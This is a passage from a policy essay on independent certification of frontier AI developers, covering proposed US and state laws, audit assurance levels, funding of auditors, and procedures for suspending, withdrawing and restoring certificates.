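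Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stricter rule in a June 2026 essay quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis. He wanted the government to treat frontier models like aircraft. Developers would have to submit the models to testing and audits, and the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". A developer could then lose approval for a model even if there was no emergency. The FRONTIER Act would leave a model with serious but not imminent problems on sale while its developer and the IVO exchanged letters.

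### Connecticut and the White House Accord

Connecticut kept the link between certification and liability that California dropped. According to AI Frontiers, the Connecticut law creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs. Certification helps a company in court but doesn't protect it completely.

A limit of five IVOs makes each approval valuable and could give IVOs considerable power over companies that want the legal advantage. If only one or two IVOs are active, a company that loses its certificate might be unable to get another elsewhere. The advantage is smaller than a full safe harbour, so a company could also defend itself without a certificate.

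The advocacy group ARI opposes such advantages in federal law. It argues that compliance should not by itself create immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability. This would preserve injured people's claims, but it would weaken a certifier's leverage because a developer would have less to lose if its certification were revoked. Fewer developers would also volunteer for a demanding audit. California's law may show how large this drop would be, since it offers participating developers only evidence that a court may weigh.

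Under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that Desai criticised, no government approves the assessors, so no government can arbitrarily withdraw approval. But this also means that no public body can remove an assessor that is too lenient, while a signatory can replace one it finds too strict.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk audits. SB 813 would probably survive because it regulates only auditors who volunteer. But a state could not require developers to obtain certification before releasing a model, and only the federal government could make an auditor's approval of catastrophic-risk safeguards compulsory.

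### Who picks the auditor

LawAI's critique is that developers would typically choose and pay their own IVOs. An IVO that wants to keep a client has a financial reason to be lenient, much as TÜV did with PIP. The client can also be far richer than its auditor. If an IVO earned half its revenue from one frontier developer, losing that contract could threaten it more than a distant risk of losing its licence.

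Supporters of IVOs reply that private auditors understand the technology better than government agencies do and can update their standards faster. They expect competition to keep audit quality high and rely on the state to remove bad auditors. Under Ball's plan, a developer that chose a lax auditor would risk losing its safe harbour, so it would not simply look for the easiest audit.

That reply depends on the safe harbour. Without one, as in California's enacted law, a developer loses little if its auditor loses its designation. The FRONTIER Act gives developers a different reason to avoid a lax IVO, because if the government revoked the IVO's licence, they would have to find another. This might be inconvenient, but it would be much less serious than exposure to every tort claim.

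Both measures restrict conflicts of interest. SB 813 lets an IVO charge reasonable market rates but prohibits any payment that depends on the result. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to disclose their funding and demonstrate their independence from the industry, and a federal watchdog would report every year on whether they were independent in practice. Such rules stop a developer from paying a bonus for a good report, but not from hiring another IVO after a bad one. An IVO may therefore soften its report to keep the client, even if no one discusses money.

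The critique proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risks would have to pay for the resulting harm, so it would have a reason to investigate properly. AIUC's founders make the same argument for their certificates, and it has the same limits here.

Compulsory insurance could also move the problem of arbitrary withdrawal from the auditor to the insurer. If a developer needed insurance to operate, an insurer could stop it from selling any model by cancelling its policy. The insurer might cancel because the developer had become too dangerous, or because other customers disliked being associated with it. A law requiring insurance would therefore need rules on when an insurer could cancel, just as a law on IVOs needs rules on when they can lose their licences.

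## A design for frontier AI certificates: granting, monitoring and withdrawing

California's law and the FRONTIER Act bill set out how a government can remove an auditor, but neither specifies when an auditor may end a developer's certificate. A private scheme would need its own rules for that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed plan to build on. Its contributors include Dean Ball and staff of METR and AIUC.

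Under the proposed design, auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against outside standards. The audit should cover the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. A developer might control its best-known product well while an internal version has wider permissions and weaker safeguards. It might also protect its public service but leave the servers that store its models exposed. An auditor who examined only the product would miss both problems. Similarly, most certificates now on sale would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

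### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by *AI Assurance Level* (AAL). The higher the level, the less the auditor takes on trust.

An AAL-1 audit usually examines one AI system for a few weeks. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The auditor also interviews key staff and receives signed statements from the company on matters such as training. The audit can reveal dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It can't show whether staff do what the documents describe, and it would not detect deliberate concealment.

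An AAL-2 audit takes months. The auditor sees some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and the documents behind its safety decisions. It interviews staff across several departments, repeats some of the company's own tests, and checks that customers are using the model it examined. This is enough to catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it.

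At AAL-3, the auditor stays for years, has full access to every model and may investigate any system or decision. It monitors changes continuously and accounts for the company's computing power, so it would probably notice a large secret training run. It could still miss very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring.

AAL-4 is for readers who assume the developer will cheat if it can. Several independently chosen teams would inspect sites without warning, test chips for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The idea comes partly from arms control. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a safety agreement between the United States and China might need such audits.

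| Level | Estimated cost | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are very uncertain, and the dates for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would come soon. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Even AAL-2 would be a small expense for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but a start-up might struggle to pay for AAL-1.

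Developers have since begun to offer outsiders more access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has begun to receive employee-level access and will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Such access might support an AAL-2 audit or better. But a customer can't learn what the evaluator checked from the phrase "employee-level access", whereas an assurance level gives at least some idea.

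### Who pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues would limit an auditor's dependence on the developer that pays it, starting with rules common in financial auditing. The fee must not depend on the result, the lead auditor may not hold shares in the developer, and no single client should provide too much of the firm's revenue. Other fields typically set that revenue limit at 10% or 15%. They warn that frontier auditors might find this limit hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers.

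An auditor that follows these rules will still want to keep its client, so at AAL-3 someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. Possible payers include insurers, a fund run by a regulator, large business customers and an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because they benefit from an accurate assessment. They don't recommend a specific payment model because there is little evidence about any of them, but they call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

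Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests a common fund that frontier developers would pay into. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help start it. If a developer had to keep paying after losing its certificate, the auditor would lose much less by withdrawing it. But if the developers also controlled the fund, they could jointly stop funding an auditor they all found too strict.

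Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and was discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The same rule is sensible for certifiers, because a consulting firm with a large partnership has much more to lose than its audit fee.

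### Compliance and adequacy

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) defines a *compliance review* as a check on whether a developer follows its published safety framework. An *adequacy review* assesses whether the framework and the safeguards are sufficient. A developer that promises to test its models for hacking skills once a year, and does so, passes a compliance review even if it releases a new model every month.

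The paper, led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives examples of promises that are too vague to check. In one, Anthropic says it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Anthropic cannot break this promise, because "may" does not require it to do anything. Homewood and colleagues would replace such wording with conditions that trigger an action. They also suggest turning commitments into *controls*, specific measures that a reviewer can look for. For example, a developer may want its *safety case* (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe) to stay accurate after release. Its controls would include naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threats every quarter.

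They describe reviews at three levels of ambition. At the lowest, a large accounting firm occasionally reads high-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the developer announces only that a review took place. This would be too little for a certificate, because such documents show mainly what a company intends to do. At the next level, the developer also hires an AI evaluation firm, lets the reviewers read internal reports and interview staff, and has the review repeated every year. It agrees to delay certain actions, such as releasing a model, if it breaks its framework in a few key areas. That is a reasonable minimum for a certificate of compliance. The most thorough reviews add technical evidence, such as system logs.

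### What the certificate should name

A precise certificate restricts the certifier as well as the developer. This invented example is for a company that runs hacking tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company | Example AI and two named subsidiaries |
| Models | Version 4.2 with listed tools and filters, including internal use |
| Safety claims | Staff test hacking skills only on isolated networks, and someone investigates every alert within an hour |
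| Assumptions | The isolation software has not changed, and the logs are complete |
| Assurance | AAL-2, compliance only; the auditor did not examine training data |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if an assumption fails |

An evaluator can show whether each safety claim is true. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases its proposed assessments on such claims. To withdraw this certificate, a certifier would have to identify the claim or assumption that had failed, which would be hard if its real objection was to the developer's lobbying. If the certificate attested only that the company was "responsible", almost any conduct could be relevant, as it was under the declaration of values that B Lab used against Havas.

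The entry for models needs the most detail. Developers run many versions at once, and a new tool or a looser filter can make the same model more dangerous. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a certificate to specify the model version, its safety settings and how the developer makes it available. Naming the subsidiaries makes clear in advance whose conduct counts, which was unclear in the Havas case.

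The certificate should also expire sooner than the three years usual for a management system, because a developer may release several generations of models in that time. A twelve-month term would match the annual reviews in GovAI's paper, though many of the assumptions behind the certificate will fail earlier.

### What should trigger a review

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that an AI system can respond differently to the same input because of its version, its settings or chance. A system that passed a test last month may therefore fail the same test today. Brundage and colleagues propose *continuous assurance*, in which auditors check each part of the company about as often as that part changes. They would examine the company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and incidents as they occur. Software would monitor the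 live models all the time.

If an assumption behind the certificate failed, the certifier would automatically lower the certificate's level or mark it as under review. The developer should announce changes beforehand, and the auditor should not overreact to small ones. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to matter, but the certifier can partly solve this by writing thresholds into the certificate. For example, a review could be required whenever an AI agent gains a tool for spending money or running code on someone else's computer.

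Events during development matter as well as releases. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if developers accepted this argument. But its point about timing is sound, because the attack came from an internal evaluation.

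Five kinds of event should always lead to a review. The time limits below are suggestions. The 72-hour limit matches the one for reporting incidents in the FRONTIER Act bill.

| Event | What the certifier does | What could justify suspension |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Treats it as uncertified until it has reviewed it | The developer advertises it as certified |
| Changed safety framework | Compares the two versions within 14 days | The change removes a safeguard that a certified claim depends on |
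| Serious incident | Requires a report within 72 hours and inspects the safeguards involved | A certified safeguard failed and still does not work |
| Refused access | Offers a more secure way to see the material | The developer still refuses without a good reason |
| False statement to the auditor | Asks for an explanation and rechecks whatever relied on it | A certified claim no longer has enough evidence behind it |

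A developer that refuses access may have a good reason, since nobody can undo the theft of a model. The auditor could offer to read the material at the developer's office, or send one person under a strict confidentiality agreement. If the developer still refuses and cannot justify it, Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor draw an adverse inference, that is, assume the missing evidence is unfavourable. Financial auditors already have similar rules. An arbitrator could settle disputes over whether a refusal is justified.

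Access also includes being able to talk to staff. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. If they were right, their former colleagues would have reason to say less to an auditor, even if the company never refused an interview. A certifier is badly placed to determine why someone was dismissed, but it can ask for private interviews and a written promise not to retaliate, and treat refusal of either as a denial of access.

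### Why suspension needs less proof

Brundage and colleagues would let a developer correct factual errors in a draft report, respond to its conclusions and take some disagreements to arbitration. They also propose an oversight body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, much as a government could revoke an IVO's licence. But their rules on live certification and fairness do not provide for suspension during an investigation, notice before withdrawal, an appeal against withdrawal or a way for the developer to regain its certificate.

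Automatically lowering a certificate's level works well when nobody disputes the facts, as when a developer releases a new model, but badly when an auditor suspects a hidden fault and the developer denies it. The auditor must then decide whether to act before it knows who is right.

A simple calculation shows how sure the certifier needs to be. Let *p* be the probability that the certificate is unsound. Let *H* be the harm from leaving it in force if it is unsound, and *C* the cost of acting against it if it is sound. The expected cost of waiting is *pH*, and the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is better if *pH* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

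*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *H* is 300, the harm from wrongly withdrawing the certificate is 200 and the harm from wrongly suspending it for a month is 20. The certifier should withdraw the certificate only if *p* is above 200/500, or 0.40, but should suspend it if *p* is above 20/320, or 0.0625. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the certificate is unsound, it should suspend the certificate and investigate, but not withdraw it.

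This assumes that suspension prevents the same harm as withdrawal, which is true only if people act on it. If customers keep using the model and the developer keeps running it internally, suspension may prevent very little. If suspension prevented only half the harm, the threshold would rise to 20/170, or about 0.12. Suspension is more effective when the developer has agreed in advance, as GovAI's paper suggests, to delay releases or other risky actions after an adverse review.

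With these numbers, a one-month suspension is always better than withdrawal, because it prevents the same harm at a tenth of the cost. But at 20 a month, a ten-month suspension would cost an innocent developer as much as withdrawal. A certifier that could suspend certificates indefinitely could therefore do as much damage as it would by withdrawing them, but on much weaker evidence.

The calculation includes harm to everyone, but a certifier may care mostly about its own losses. If it behaved as though *H* were 30, it would not even suspend a certificate until *p* passed 20/50, or 0.40. This is another argument for having someone other than the developer pay the auditor, or for holding the auditor liable when it ignores evidence, as the French courts did with TÜV.

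A very large *H* causes the opposite problem. If a catastrophe is rated at a million on the same scale, a 1 in 50,000 chance that the certificate is unsound would be enough to suspend it. Anyone who could describe a bad enough accident could then have a developer suspended. The certifier should therefore also need specific evidence that a certified claim is false before suspending a certificate, such as a log, a document or a witness with direct knowledge.

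### From notice to return

The following procedure would suit a developer with a certificate like the one above. Its time limits are suggestions too.

For an ordinary fault, the certifier sends a written notice that identifies the claim or assumption in question, the evidence against it and what would resolve the problem. The developer has 14 days to reply or correct the fault. This is shorter than the 30 days SGS allows, because a developer can change its models and safeguards much faster than a factory can replace its machinery. If the problem remains, someone who took no part in the audit decides what to do.

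If waiting 14 days could cause serious harm, the certifier can suspend the certificate at once. A second senior person at the certifier must agree that the evidence is specific and the danger is urgent. The suspension should cover only the affected claims and models. A fault in the hacking tests, for example, need not affect a separate certificate for how the company protects customers' data.

The developer gets a hearing within 10 days of an urgent suspension. It can see the evidence, though the certifier may hide a whistleblower's identity, and it can ask the auditor to repeat a disputed test with its engineers present. Within another week, the certifier decides whether to restore the certificate, keep it suspended while the developer fixes the fault, or withdraw it. The certifier must prove its case and cannot rely on a new reason without giving the developer a chance to answer.

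The developer then has 10 days to appeal to a panel of three people from outside the certifier, none of whom has a financial interest in either side. All certified developers pay for the panel through their fees, so a small company can afford to appeal. In the American organic programme, an appeal keeps the certificate in force, which could be dangerous for frontier AI. The suspension should instead continue during the appeal, and the withdrawal should wait for the panel's decision, due within 30 days.

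A developer that uses every step therefore gets an answer within 57 days of an urgent suspension. At the invented rate of 20 a month, a developer that had done nothing wrong would lose a little under 40 from the delay, about a fifth of the cost of withdrawal. The certifier must restore or withdraw the certificate within 60 days, unless the developer asks for more time to fix a fault.

If the panel confirms the withdrawal, the certifier still has to decide whether it covers models that customers already use. If those models are safe, the certifier can set a cut-off date, as browser makers did for Entrust, and limit the withdrawal to later models. If the fault affects the existing models, the withdrawal should cover them immediately.

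The certifier should keep the developer's entry in a public register and add the new status, its date, the claim affected and a short reason. The register should distinguish between certificates that lapsed because of a new model, those under investigation and those withdrawn for a proven fault. Otherwise customers may mistake a routine update for misconduct, or fail to notice real misconduct.

Publishing this much may require different contracts. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, in at least one contract, evaluators could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek approval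 over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A certifier can accept redactions of trade secrets, but it should not need the developer's permission to announce that a certificate is no longer valid or to give the reason in general terms.

To regain its certificate, a suspended developer must meet the conditions in the original notice. The certifier should require evidence that the correction works, not just a plan. If the certifier finds another fault, it must issue a separate notice rather than add a condition to the original one. These limits on the certifier matter most at this stage, when the developer will agree to almost anything. A developer whose certificate has been withdrawn can apply again at any time, but needs a new audit.

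### Is a developer's honesty relevant?

An auditor has to believe much of what a company's managers tell it, especially at the two lower assurance levels. GovAI's paper lists signed statements from management among a reviewer's sources. Suppose an auditor checks 50 of a developer's 500 safety controls and relies on such statements for the other 450. If it discovers that managers lied about one of those 450, it has reason to doubt the rest, even if all 50 controls it tested worked. A certifier could reasonably conclude that it can't certify a company whose managers have lied to its auditor.

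But a general requirement of honesty lets the certifier punish almost any conduct it dislikes. It could call a chief executive dishonest for opposing a law he once supported, giving money to a politician through a trade association, or making an optimistic forecast to investors. This is again Rabbi Mesas's argument in *Raskin* that an owner who breaks one rule can't be trusted to keep another.

The argument from the auditor's dependence is sound, but it supports a much narrower rule. The auditor depends on particular statements about particular safeguards, and it can list them. It does not depend on what the developer tells voters about tax policy. A clause could draw the line as follows:

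1. The certifier may suspend or withdraw the certificate if the developer knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor false information, hides or alters evidence, or punishes someone for giving the auditor truthful information.
2. The information or evidence must concern a claim or assumption named in the certificate.
3. The certifier must identify the deception, its evidence and the claim or assumption affected. An honest mistake is not deception if the developer corrects it promptly.
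4. The certifier may not use the developer's lobbying, lawsuits, political donations, opinions or criticism of the certifier as evidence of dishonesty.
5. If the developer knowingly makes a false statement of fact to anyone else about a named claim or assumption, the certifier may review that claim, even if the developer made the statement while lobbying.

PIP would have lost its certificates under this clause for deceiving TÜV's auditors about the gel. A developer would keep its certificate if it were convicted of tax fraud, or if it lobbied against compulsory certification, even if the certifier strongly supported it.

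If a developer lied to legislators by saying that it ran all its hacking tests on isolated networks, the certifier could review the claim under paragraph 5. It could withdraw the certificate if the review showed that the claim was false, or if the developer had told the auditor the same lie. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors would not count as deception, even if Mowshowitz is right that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because a company can break a public promise without lying to an auditor. The promise would matter only if the certificate named it.

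The clause may seem too lenient towards a developer that forged safety data for a product outside the certificate, since such a forgery is much better evidence about the developer's other safety data than its politics would be. The certifier should be able to respond by running more tests and relying less on the developer's signed statements, but should withdraw the certificate only if those tests find a problem. Extra tests can become a punishment, since an AAL-2 audit may cost over $1 million, so the certifier should be able to order them only for dishonesty about safety evidence.

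Proving that someone lied is also difficult, and the developer will often say it made a mistake. The certifier usually won't need to settle this before it acts. If a false statement leaves a safety claim without enough evidence, the certifier can suspend the certificate for that reason alone. Intent matters more when the developer wants the certificate back. After an honest mistake, the auditor need only recheck the affected claim, but after a lie it should verify everything it had accepted on the developer's word.
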